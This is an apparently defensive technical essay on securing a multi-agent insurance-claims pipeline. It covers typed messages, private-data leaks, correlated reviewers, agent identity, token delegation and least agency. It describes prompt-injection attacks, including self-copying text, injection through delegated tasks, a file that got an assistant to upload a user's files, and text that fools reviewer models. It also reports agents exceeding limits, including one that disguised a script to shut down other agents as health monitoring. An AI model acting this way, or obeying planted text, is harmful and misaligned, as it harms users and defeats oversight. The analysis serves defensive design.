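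The design also does not show why the second agent complied. Its system prompt told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so a request from one looked like ordinary work. Tests of six coding products by He, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that this resemblance to ordinary work matters more than anything the agent believes about other agents. Their attacks mostly failed while the hostile text was a tool result, but achieved every goal once the main agent had delegated that text as a task.

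Those products are much newer than the models in the two 2025 papers, which range from GPT-4o to Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models resist injection better, so the 2025 percentages are not reliable estimates for a pipeline built today. But the 2026 results show that delegation can still undo a product's resistance.

An attack can also spread from one agent to another. Triedman and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Tiwari (2024) in which planted text told each agent to copy the text into its output, where the next agent would read it. Systems running on GPT-4o took the harmful action more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues (2025) sent similar text through a simulated company in which every employee's email program had an AI assistant. The text spread and extracted confidential data, though its success depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old emails.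 They also built a filter that stops an email if it is too similar to the conversation before it. The filter could catch text that has to copy itself, but it may miss a false repair price, which can pass from C to O to D as a single number.

### Fixed fields and checks in ordinary code

Text that copies itself can spread only through messages long enough to hold it. Typed messages have no room for it because each field has a declared type and a set of permitted values, and a conventional program rejects anything else. The forms that helped the pipeline pass the Rule of Two are typed messages. Typed messages need not make agents less useful, at least where roles are fixed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports experiments on groups of Claude agents, notes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined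 inputs and outputs.

The program has to reject any value that doesn't match its field's declared type, because the agents may not. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated their attacks on three models with a tool meant only to test whether a network address responds. The attack through another agent now failed, because the receiving agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. The direct and document attacks still succeeded, because the models put the attacker's extra text into the address field and the tool accepted it. With a file-search tool that could also start other programs, the attack through another agent worked again on all three models.

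In the claims pipeline, C's message reaches D through O, as part of a payment. For the genuine invoice of £1,840, the insurer could handle it like this:

1. C fills in two fields, a low price of £1,500 and a high price of £2,100. The program around C adds the claim number, the type of repair, the addresses of the pages C opened and the time.
2. The program checks that both prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5,000 and that the low one does not exceed the high one.
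3. It checks that the high price is at most twice the low one, and at most 25% above the highest price the insurer has accepted for this repair in the past year. If that was £2,100, the ceiling is £2,625.
4. It labels both prices as coming from the web.
5. A second program confirms that the invoice falls within the range, subtracts the excess of £250 and stores the result, £1,590.
6. D receives the claim number and the amount. The payment service compares the amount with the stored result and refuses to pay if they differ.

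If the planted page makes C return £1,500 to £5,000, step 3 rejects the answer because the high price is more than three times the low one. A claimant who guesses the rules could aim for £2,000 to £2,600, which passes. His £2,600 invoice is then accepted, though an accurate range would have limited him to £2,100. The checks have cut his gain to £500 a claim, but 200 such claims in a day could still cost the insurer £100,000, so it should also watch the average price for each type of repair.

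Inflated prices can raise the ceiling in step 3, because every price the insurer accepts becomes part of next year's comparison. Four increases of 25% would take the highest accepted price from £2,100 past the £5,000 limit. The insurer can prevent this by comparing new prices only with those an employee has confirmed.

The page addresses in step 1 are the price's provenance, a record, kept with a value, of where it came from. If someone later finds that a page was planted, the insurer can look up every claim for which C opened it. The record cannot show which page determined the number, but it can show that both ends of a range come from one site, which is a good reason to ask for another source.

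The surrounding program should write this record, because an agent's own labels can be false. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's experiments, describes three agents whose tasks conflicted. One, running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote a script to shut down the other agents' programs and disguised it as "system health monitoring".

Some messages, such as an explanation for a claims handler, have to stay in free text. He, Dai and colleagues propose scoring each message for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality. Their system calculates the scores from a model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each part of its input. The system was trained on examples from a set of more than 20,000 messages, and its scores separated good messages from bad ones more clearly than GPT-4o's ratings did. It can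 block low-scoring messages and keep a record for each agent, so that operators can isolate an agent that repeatedly fails.

This would help with a confused or badly biased agent. A planted price is harder to catch because the message containing it can be fluent, relevant and consistent, so only the factual score could reveal it. That score would have to be based on what plumbers charge locally. Each agent's record would not help much either if C is misled on one claim and reliable on the next 50.

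### An agent that may answer only yes or no

The narrowest possible form for a message is a single yes or no. Suppose the insurer adds an agent that reads the claimant's account and answers whether the damage came from a burst pipe, which the policy covers, rather than a slow leak, which it excludes. The answer cannot contain an instruction, but text planted in the account can still turn a "no" into a "yes". O then receives a valid message, and the insurer may pay up to £5,000 that it does not owe. No check on the message's form can catch this, because both answers are allowed.

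A series of such answers can also leak data. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so n answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so 27 answers are enough to identify it, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. The attacker would have to get an agent that knows the number to base its answers on the digits, then infer those answers from what happens to his claims. This attack is slow and would probably attract attention, but it is still a reason to limit how many questions one claimant's text can influence, and to keep account numbers away from agents that read claimants' text.

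The danger of a wrong answer depends on what happens next. Some questions should not go to a model at all. For example, a database query can establish whether a policy was in force on 3 March by comparing dates. For other questions, the insurer can let a "no" stop the payment and send the claim to a person, while a "yes" only starts the next check, such as a surveyor's visit or a call to the plumber. A dishonest claimant who gets a wrong "yes" then still faces that check.

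The insurer also needs to know how often the agent is wrong. Employees could recheck ten randomly chosen "yes" answers each day. If 2% of those answers are wrong, they will find an error about once every five days. This rate of detection is too slow to stop a particular fraud, but over a few months the checks give a usable estimate of the error rate.

### Confidential data in internal messages

An output can be true and harmless to its reader but still contain too much information. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent produced a clean appointment confirmation after sending the patient's entire medical record to another agent.

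The researchers built 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each listing its private fields and which of them the task needed. Each of five models, the newest from late 2024, ran every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The researchers counted a leak whenever a private field the task did not need appeared in a message, in shared memory or in the final output.

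| Where private data appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work between agents made leaks of private data less common in the final output but more common in the system as a whole. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, private data appeared in an internal message or the shared memory but not in the final output. Checking only final outputs would therefore have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked. Private data appeared in internal messages in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% of runs with Mistral Large.

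These figures count needless sharing inside the system, whether or not an outsider could see it. For the insurer, that is more a weakness than a breach. But anything O has read can end up in a question to C and then in a web search, and many systems keep internal messages in logs that are open to more people than the customer database is. Internal messages leaked even without an attacker, in 69.3% of ordinary runs compared with 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks.

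Common defences did little to reduce internal leaks because they focus on final outputs. In a smaller test without attacks, filtering final outputs cut the leak rate in those outputs from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate at 31%. Asking the agents to protect privacy reduced the output rate to 19% and the internal rate to 29%.

The insurer can do better by limiting what B can send. O needs the size of the excess and whether the policy covers the damage, but not the customer's address, earlier claims or bank details. B's form can therefore hold just two yes-or-no answers and one amount. The payment service can look up the account from the claim number, which keeps the account number out of every agent's context, where an attacker might try to change it.

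Anything that leaves the company needs a further check, on its content as well as its destination. Anthropic learned this from a report about Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. A hostile file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The outgoing check allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. The check now accepts only requests that carry the credential issued for that session.

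In the claims pipeline, O's form already lets it send C only a type of repair and a region. A program can build the search query from those two values, so that C has no free text to send. Bank transfers are a less obvious route for free text, because they often include a reference that the recipient can read. The payment service should fill in the claim number there rather than let D write the reference.

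### False statements that later agents accept

An agent can mislead the others even when it is not under attack. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an agent that extracts the wrong user's identifier from a conversation. The next agent assumes the identifier is valid and retrieves the wrong person's account. Similarly, if A misreads a digit of a policy number, B can give a correct answer about the wrong customer. A program can catch many such errors by comparing the sender's email address with the one on file or, if policy numbers include a check digit, by running the check, which a number with a wrong digit will usually fail.

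When agents discuss a question freely, errors are harder to contain. According to 一水, Anthropic's agents readily believed liars and sided with a majority against a minority that held the decisive evidence. In *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, another Chinese account of the study, 冷眸 (2026) reports that in a test where each agent knew only some of the relevant facts, the best groups chose the right option about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts.

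According to 冷眸, telling agents to be more suspicious suppressed correct objections, while greater openness made them easier to manipulate. An agent that receives an unexpected claim often cannot tell from the words whether the sender is lying or is the only one who has seen the evidence.

Suppose A reports an invoice of £1,840, B reports that the policy covers accidental damage only, and a surveyor's note mentions rot that must have taken years to develop. If O asks the agents whether to pay, two of the three sources give it no reason to refuse. It is safer to have each agent submit its facts as fields and to combine them with a fixed rule, so that any sign of long-term damage stops the payment however many agents favour it. In a discussion, the agents might give too little weight to a single piece of evidence. The drawback of the rule is that a single false entry can stop an honest claim,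 which a person then has to sort out.

### Reviewer agents and shared errors

Many designers add a reviewer, an agent that examines another agent's output before anyone uses it. Reviewers can help with questions that no simple rule covers, such as whether a claimant's story fits the photographs, but they also make mistakes. For example, the model Anthropic uses to approve commands in Claude Code's automatic mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted.

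A second reviewer helps only if it catches bad payments that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad payments and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% (10% × 10%). If they always miss the same payments, both will miss 10%, the same as with one reviewer.

Most pairs will fall somewhere between. Suppose that in a share ρ of cases the second reviewer simply repeats the first one's verdict, and in the rest it judges independently. If each misses a share p of bad payments, the share that both miss is

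ρp + (1 − ρ)p².

In this model ρ is also the statistical correlation between their errors. With p = 10%, the results are:

| ρ | Two reviewers both miss | Three reviewers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The third column assumes that the third reviewer repeats the same verdict in the same cases. At ρ = 0.5, adding this reviewer reduces the missed share by less than half a percentage point, and no number of further reviewers could bring that share below 5%.

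Majority voting has the same limit. Three voters that are each wrong 10% of the time reach a wrong majority 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 6.4% of the time if their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5. Letting voters see one another's verdicts will probably raise that rate further, given how readily Anthropic's agents followed the majority.

ρ is likely to be well above zero for copies of one model. 冷眸 reports that agents sharing a base model varied little in behaviour and tended to make the same key decisions. 新智元 concludes in *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026) that if one copy makes a mistake, all the copies are likely to make it. These accounts describe how the agents acted but give no measured correlation between reviewers' errors.

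However, one result from the same study suggests that changing how a model works can change what it overlooks. Anthropic had 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents of the same model working separately. The group found 266 flaws but missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found. This is weak evidence about reviewers because the two searches differed in budget and in the code they covered.

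The insurer can measure ρ for its own reviewers by giving both of them 200 past payments that turned out to be wrong. If each misses 20 and their errors are independent, they should share about two of those misses. If they share 11, the joint rate is 5.5% and ρ is 0.5. The estimate applies only to errors like those in the sample. An attacker will look for a payment that both reviewers approve, so low average error rates give little protection.

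Giving reviewers different evidence probably matters more than using different models. In one of He, Chen and colleagues' tests, the reviewing model approved a dangerous action because it relied on the same misleading label as the agent it was reviewing. Two models from different companies could both make that mistake if they read only O's account of a claim. The insurer could instead give one reviewer the invoice and photographs and the other the customer's claims history, without showing either of them O's explanation. A conventional program makes a good third reviewer because persuasive wording can't change its result.

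Adding reviewers also delays more honest customers. If two independent reviewers each wrongly stop 5% of honest payments, and either can stop a payment, 9.75% of honest payments will be held up. On a day with 200 honest payments, claims handlers would have about 20 such cases instead of 10.

### Outputs that a program can prove correct

For some tasks, a program can check the finished work completely, so the reliability of the agent that produced it hardly matters. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They worked in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. Agents submitted each proof to a shared collection, where an automatic grader checked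 it, so a faulty proof would fail even if no other agent noticed the mistake.

The agents also shared a database in which they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Lean does not check the notes, so a false one could have led other agents to waste time on a hopeless approach, but it could not have made an invalid proof valid.

A correct proof does not show that an agent behaved well while writing it, and Anthropic did not rely on the grader for security. Each agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without internet access, a classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Martin says this is because no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

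The claims pipeline has a few outputs of this kind. A program can recompute £1,840 − £250, confirm that the policy was in force and match the account to the customer, regardless of what the agents have read. But the insurer can only check C's estimate of the usual price by comparing it with other evidence. Even a perfect checker relies on what people give it. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but the researchers had to make sure it was the right statement. Similarly, the insurer's programs can confirm that £1,590 follows from the invoice, but a surveyor or plumber still has to confirm that the pipe burst.

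## Identity, delegated authority and permission for each action

When D requests a payment, the payment service has to decide whether to make it. The checks on the agents' messages help to establish what the payment should be, but not who is entitled to order it. To decide that, the service needs to know which agent is asking, for which person and for what task, and whether the insurer's rules allow this action now.

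| Question | What can happen if nobody asks it |
|---|---|
| Which agent is asking? | C gets hold of D's password and makes a payment |
| For which person? | D pays £4,000 for a trainee who may approve only £500 |
| For what task? | D uses the approval for one claim to pay another |
| Do the rules allow this action now? | D pays a claim that the fraud team froze ten minutes earlier |

### An identity for each agent

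The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to give it an employee's login or an API key, which is a long password for programs. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes both as old mistakes that early agent projects are repeating. An API key does not show who is using it, usually gives broad access, and is often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. If D logs in as an employee, the records cannot show whether the employee or D made a payment.

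The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. They also recommend that operators keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key that is not in it. The insurer's registry would have five entries, even if all five agents run on the same model.

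D's program has a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret, and a certificate signed by the insurer links the public key to D's name. In ordinary web browsing, only the website proves its identity this way, but mutual TLS requires both ends of a connection to do so. When D's program connects to the payment service, each side sends its certificate and signs data from that connection with its private key. A thief who has copied D's certificate but not its private key cannot produce D's signature.

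Mutual TLS does not ensure non-repudiation, contrary to what the agencies say, so a sender could later deny having sent a message. Both sides of a TLS connection share the keys that protect its messages, so a recording of the connection cannot prove to an auditor which side wrote an instruction. The insurer also needs a signature on the instruction itself to prove who wrote it.

D's program still has to get its first key from somewhere, and storing a password for the purpose would bring back the original problem. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for identifying running software, offers a way around this:

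1. The insurer's engineers register a rule, for example that a program started from the approved payment-agent files on a claims server is D.
2. When the program starts, it asks a small service on the same machine for an identity.
3. That service finds out from the operating system which program is calling and compares the answer with the rule.
4. If they match, the program receives a certificate that lasts perhaps an hour, and the service renews it for as long as the program runs.

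SPIFFE identifies a running program, not the text its model is reading, so C has the same valid identity before and after it reads a planted page. The insurer also has to run each agent as a separate program, because agents inside one program would share its identity.

### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account. The user signs in to an authorisation server, which issues the program a token stating what it may do. The program presents the token to a service and never receives the user's password.

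Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The NIST post recommends tokens that expire quickly, cover a narrow set of actions and work at only one service. It also recommends tying each token to a private key with a method such as DPoP. The program signs every request with that key, so a stolen token is useless without it.

An ordinary token may name only the user, so an agent's requests look like the user's own. OAuth token exchange, a 2020 extension, can identify both. The agent sends the authorisation server the user's token and proof of its own identity, and receives a new token that names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the agent later passes the work on, the next token can name the new actor and keep a record of the earlier one.

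### A delegation from a claims handler to D

Suppose a claims handler may pay up to £10,000 on any home-insurance claim. She assigns the burst-pipe claim, number 4471, to the pipeline.

1. The program around O exchanges her token and O's credential for a token that covers only claim 4471, up to £5,000, for an hour. The payment service does not accept this token. O's program can use it only to have other agents work on the claim.
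2. After the checks on cover and price, a conventional program stores the amount to pay, £1,590.
3. The program around D presents O's token and D's credential to the authorisation server. The server reads the stored amount and issues a token for one payment of £1,590 on claim 4471.
4. D requests the payment. Its program attaches the token, and the payment service checks every field before it pays.

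The surrounding programs handle the tokens, which never enter an agent's context, so no planted text can talk an agent into revealing one.

| Holder | Claims | Payment limit | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | Any home-insurance claim | £10,000 a claim | Her working session |
| O | 4471 | £5,000 | 1 hour |
| D | 4471 | £1,590, once | 5 minutes |

Each row allows less than the one above it. If A₀ is the set of actions open to the handler and Aₖ the set after the k-th delegation, the authorisation server has to make sure that

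Aₖ ⊆ Aₖ₋₁.

However many agents join the chain, the last one can never do anything that the handler could not. D's token needs these fields:

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The insurer's authorisation server | Tokens made by someone else |
| Subject | Claims handler 0172 | Payments beyond her authority |
| Current actor | D | Use by another agent |
| Earlier actor | O | A gap in the record of who delegated what |
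| Audience | The payment service | Use at the customer database |
| Task | Claim 4471 | Payment of another claim |
| Action | Pay £1,590 to the account on file | A different amount or account |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Use long after the approval |
| Token number | A number that the server never reuses | A second payment with the same token |
| Key | A fingerprint of D's public key | Use by a thief |

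The token exchange standard provides a format for the chain but doesn't require each step to narrow the authority, so the insurer needs to add that rule to its authorisation server. The standard includes earlier actors only for the record and requires services to base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor. An insurer that wanted its payment service to refuse any request that had passed through C would have to go beyond the standard.

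Many claims will arrive by email and go through the pipeline before any employee sees them, so naming a handler on those payments would make the record false. NIST's post allows an agent's identity to be tied to the "user or system operating the agent", so the token could name the claims system as its subject. The insurer would then separately record which manager answers for that system, and give the system a lower limit than a handler who has read the claim.

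Forbidding agents from delegating at all would be simpler, but it would not remove the need to delegate. If O cannot pass on part of its authority, an engineer in a hurry may give D the handler's full login, which carries more authority and leaves a worse record. Alan Karp, a longstanding advocate of capability security, opposes such bans in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (2026). The six agencies take a middle position, allowing approved delegations and requiring an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants for any others. They also want to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

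### The confused deputy

The narrowing in the table protects against the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose the file where the compiler saved debugging information, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

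Hardy pointed out that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own installation, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for each file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

The six agencies give a modern version in their May 2026 guidance. An organisation uses an agent to manage purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when the agent is first deployed. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts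 and approve payments. The activity triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action under its own identity.

Separate identities would not have stopped this attack, because the procurement agent's identity was never in doubt. A token limited to one purchase would have stopped the attacker from changing other contracts, and a field naming the requester would have made the logs more useful.

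A capability works less well when the deputy is a language model. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, so its programmers could have made it use the user's authority for the debugging file and its own for the statistics. O's model cannot reliably trace its choice of claim 4471 over 4472 to particular words in its context. The software around the agents therefore has to attach the authority, as the authorisation server does when it fixes the claim and the amount in D's token.

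### Whose permissions an agent should have

An agent could inherit the permissions of the person it works for. The guidance gives a good example of why this would help. A company gives an agent permission to install software updates and write anywhere in its file systems. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. If it had inherited the insider's permissions, the deletion would have failed.

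But most people have far more access than any one task needs. Valente and Zalewski use the term "ambient authority" for an agent receiving all of its user's permissions, many of which were already excessive. A handler may be able to open 40,000 customer records, while the burst-pipe claim requires one. She is unlikely to open them all in an afternoon, but an agent easily could. It is also not always clear whose permissions an agent should inherit. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several parties within a single task.

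An agent with its own permissions can be identified and limited, but if it serves many people, it needs enough access for all of them. One example in the guidance is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it should see only those of the person asking. A user could get such a bot to reveal other people's meetings, which would make it a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own access.

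The insurer can require an action to pass both tests, along with a limit for the task:

allowed = P(agent) ∩ P(user) ∩ P(task).

B may read any customer record but may not change any. The handler may read and change home insurance records, and the task concerns one policyholder. The intersection of these three limits is permission to read that policyholder's record. The insider's request to delete the logs would also fail, because he does not have permission to delete them.

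The intersection can be too strict. Suppose the insurer adds an agent that checks claimants against a fraud register that handlers aren't allowed to read. Under the rule, the agent couldn't read it either. The insurer has to make an exception that lets the agent use its own authority but restricts its answer to "proceed" or "refer to the fraud team". This deliberately creates a deputy, so the exception needs a named owner and a limit on how many people one handler can ask about.

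### Least agency

An agent with only the permissions it needs can still use them in ways that nobody intended. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, such as trying to add malicious code to a public software project. They did not have to escape from their test environment. Bhushan attributes the problem to a gap between what the agents could do and what their operators meant them to do.

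Least agency addresses this gap. Least privilege limits which tools and data an agent can reach, and least agency also limits what the agent may do with a tool, how often and where.

| Agent | Least privilege | What least agency adds |
|---|---|---|
| B | Read customer records but not change them | Only the record for the current claim, at most three lookups |
| C | Search the web, with no access to customer data | Only for repair prices, at most ten searches a claim |
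| D | Make payments of up to £5,000 | One payment a claim, to the account on file, after the checks on cover and price |

Least privilege and least agency overlap. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege already excludes any permission that the job does not need, and permission to make a second payment on a settled claim could count as unnecessary. Least agency is more useful for deciding how much choice the agent should have in the first place, which access rules do not address.

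D may not need a model at all. The authorisation server now fixes the claim and the amount, and the payment service finds the account, so the model has nothing left to decide. A conventional program could send the request more cheaply and would be unaffected by any persuasive text. The six agencies advise organisations to consider simpler alternatives for repetitive tasks, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive ones. Paying out up to £1 million a day is hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive. The insurer might keep an agent to work out why the bank rejected a payment and propose a correction, without the power to make it.

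### Checking permission at each action

Another of the agencies' scenarios shows how a correct decision can become dangerous over time. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer-support tickets and retrieve account details. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without a thorough review and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on stored approvals and can call account-management functions that should need a new check each time. Because little separates the agents from one another, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

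Saltzer and Schroeder warned against remembering the result of an earlier check. In the claims pipeline, D's program might confirm at 9:00 a.m. that D can make payments. If the fraud team freezes a claim at 11:00, D could still pay it at 11:05 because the program relies on the morning's approval.

Short-lived tokens shorten this window but don't eliminate it, because a program can do a lot in five minutes. Suppose D's token allowed any payment within its daily limits. A thief with both the token and D's private key could make a payment every 1.5 seconds and use up the day's 200 payments in five minutes. A token for one payment on one claim limits the loss to £1,590, however long the token lasts.

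The payment service should therefore consult the policy decision point before each payment, even when the token is valid, to check whether anything has changed since the server issued the token. The agencies recommend this check for every request and a new cryptographic proof of the agent's identity before every privileged call. The checks add little time at the insurer's scale. If each claim takes ten tool calls and each check takes 50 milliseconds, a day's 200 claims add 100 seconds in total.

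Even so, a check that considers each action separately will miss harm that builds up over many actions. For example, B can look up one customer for each of 200 claims without breaking any rule, but the pattern would be alarming if all 200 customers lived in the same street.

### Google's Beyond Zero

Google's proposed successor to BeyondCorp addresses both individual actions and patterns of actions. BeyondCorp decides whether a person may use an application. In Beyond Zero, Valente and Zalewski propose deciding instead whether to allow each action on a resource, such as reading a particular document. The same rules apply whether the request comes through a web page, an API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

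The architecture has four parts. The first is an AI system that uses personnel files, project records and company documents to maintain a description of the company, covering who each person or agent is, what everyone is working on and how sensitive each document is. The second collects records of activity, including agents' prompts, plans and tool calls. The third is a reasoning engine that uses the description and the records to decide whether to allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge. The fourth carries out the challenges and restricts access when necessary.

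Valente and Zalewski mention authorising tens of millions of concurrent actions per second, which leaves no time to analyse each one at length. The system therefore works out most facts in advance and stores them as simple attributes, such as "assigned to customers A, B and C". At the moment of access, it compares those attributes with the policy. Slower analysis runs alongside and looks for patterns, such as someone opening 500% more files than colleagues in similar jobs. Its findings affect later decisions, including those about other applications.

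Fixed rules, which the paper calls the "floor", apply to every access. The AI-driven layer above them adds obstacles when an action looks risky or out of character. A challenge requires more evidence before the action goes ahead: an explanation, a touch on a security key, a manager's approval or a photograph of the user at the machine. A containment, which is harder to undo, removes some or all of a person's or agent's access. In some cases only the security team can restore it, perhaps after an interview.

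In one of the paper's invented cases, a system administrator logs in as usual but, in another window, looks up basic facts that any experienced colleague would know. The system records this as a sign of risk. When a rapid series of powerful commands follows, the system blocks them until the administrator touches a security key.

The main example concerns SalesGenie, an agent with permission to read sales reports:

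1. SalesGenie tries to open a highly sensitive planning document in Google Drive.
2. Under BeyondCorp, the request succeeds. The agent and its user both have valid certificates, and both may read sales reports.
3. Beyond Zero also considers the user's job, which is limited to financial-services accounts in the north-east, and some recent attempts to open unrelated files.
4. The document is marked "Highly Confidential", and a policy requires a matching work assignment for anything with that mark. The user has none.
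5. The user must confirm that the request was intentional and then get approval from the team that owns the document.
6. The user fails to do so. Meanwhile, a slower analysis finds signs that someone is trying to take data out of the company, and the system contains the user.

Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make nearly all containment decisions itself and refer the rest to people.

The policy in step 4 is a fixed rule that would have caught the request without judging motives. At that point, the AI prepared the facts the rule relies on, which were the document's sensitivity and the user's assignment. An insurer could copy that part at modest cost because its claims system already records which handler has which claim. A fixed rule can use that record to stop B from opening any other customer's file.

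The paper describes an architecture but reports no measurements, such as how many attacks the system stopped or how many honest users it interrupted. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Google's July announcement, two of the company's executives wrote that early internal deployments were detecting access abuse better, but they gave no figures (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026). They called the paper the first in a series that would share data from the deployments. By September, Google had given no dates for later papers, according to InfoQ's report on Valente and Zalewski, whom it describes as former Google employees. The report also quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, who supports the goals but calls the paper "aspirational" and warns ordinary companies not to imitate Google.

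### When the right agent does the wrong thing

None of these controls detects false claims. If the dishonest claimant's £2,600 invoice passes the price checks, the insurer overpays even though every field in D's token is correct.

Beyond Zero's AI layer is meant for such gaps, because it can compare an agent's intent with its user's and with company policy. But here the two intents agree, since the handler wants to pay valid claims and O is trying to do that based on a false price. The layer might detect that the claimant's invoices are always near the top of the range, but that is evidence about the claimant, not about any agent's intent.

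An attacker can also try to deceive the judging model, since it reads prompts, plans and explanations that may contain the attacker's words. Attacks on coding products by He, Chen and colleagues got past a reviewing model this way. InfoQ quotes one commenter's general objection: "Non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea." Practitioners add that decisions based on probabilities are harder to predict, test and audit.

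In Valente and Zalewski's design, the fixed rules form a floor that holds whatever the AI layer outputs, which limits the effect of deceiving that layer. If F is the set of actions that the fixed rules permit and J the set that the AI layer accepts, the system allows only F ∩ J. Deceptive input can make J too large, but the system still allows nothing outside F. For example, no story about flood damage can get a payment of £6,200 past a fixed limit of £5,000.

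This is a good reply as long as the AI layer can only add restrictions, but the paper doesn't always meet that condition. The mature system it describes would let people skip a security-key check when the reasoning engine rates the risk as low. An attacker who could make a session look routine would then face fewer checks than under fixed rules. The insurer can avoid this by letting the AI layer add checks but never waive them.

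The floor of fixed rules also depends on where its facts come from. In the SalesGenie example, the rule about confidential documents works only if the AI has marked the document correctly and the project records are accurate. If the AI had marked the planning document as routine, the rule would have let the agent in even though it was applied correctly. The rule could also fail if an employee can edit his own list of assignments. A £5,000 limit avoids this problem because the payment service reads the amount directly from the request. For each fixed rule, the insurer should ask whether a model, or anyone with an interest in the result, supplies any of the facts.

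A judge can also raise false alarms. Anthropic's command reviewer blocks roughly 0.4% of harmless commands. At that rate, 2,000 actions a day would lead to eight needless challenges a day. Handlers could cope with eight, but with 80 they might start approving without reading. NIST's post calls this consent fatigue and compares it to attacks that send a user login prompts until the user accepts one. Challenges therefore need to be rare, and each should show the handler the amount, the account and the reason for the alarm, taken from the insurer's records and not from an agent's explanation.

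### NIST's work and the protocols in late 2026

The individual tools for agent identity are mostly ready, but there is no agreed way to combine them yet. In February 2026, NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and perhaps demonstrate them in working systems. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the Identiverse conference programme entry for a session on what NIST had learned from them. The entry calls the demonstration project "planned".

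NIST has published smaller pieces in the meantime. In September, it finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The August blog post began a series on agent identity, which continued in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

In August 2025, NIST proposed control overlays as a separate effort. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, for one kind of system. The proposal included one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. An overlay could require the insurer to record delegations, but it would not define the format of the token that records them.

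That is a job for protocol standards, which are at different stages:

| Standard | What it would do for the claims pipeline | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and token exchange | Issue tokens that name the handler and D | In use |
| SPIFFE | Give each agent's program an identity | In use |
| DPoP | Tie a token to D's key | In use |
| Rich Authorization Requests | State the exact amount and claim in a token | Published |
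| Transaction Tokens | Carry the task and its limits from agent to agent | In development |
| WIMSE | Identify programs across several systems | In development |
| FIDO's work on agents | Tie an agent's credential to a consumer's identity | Early |

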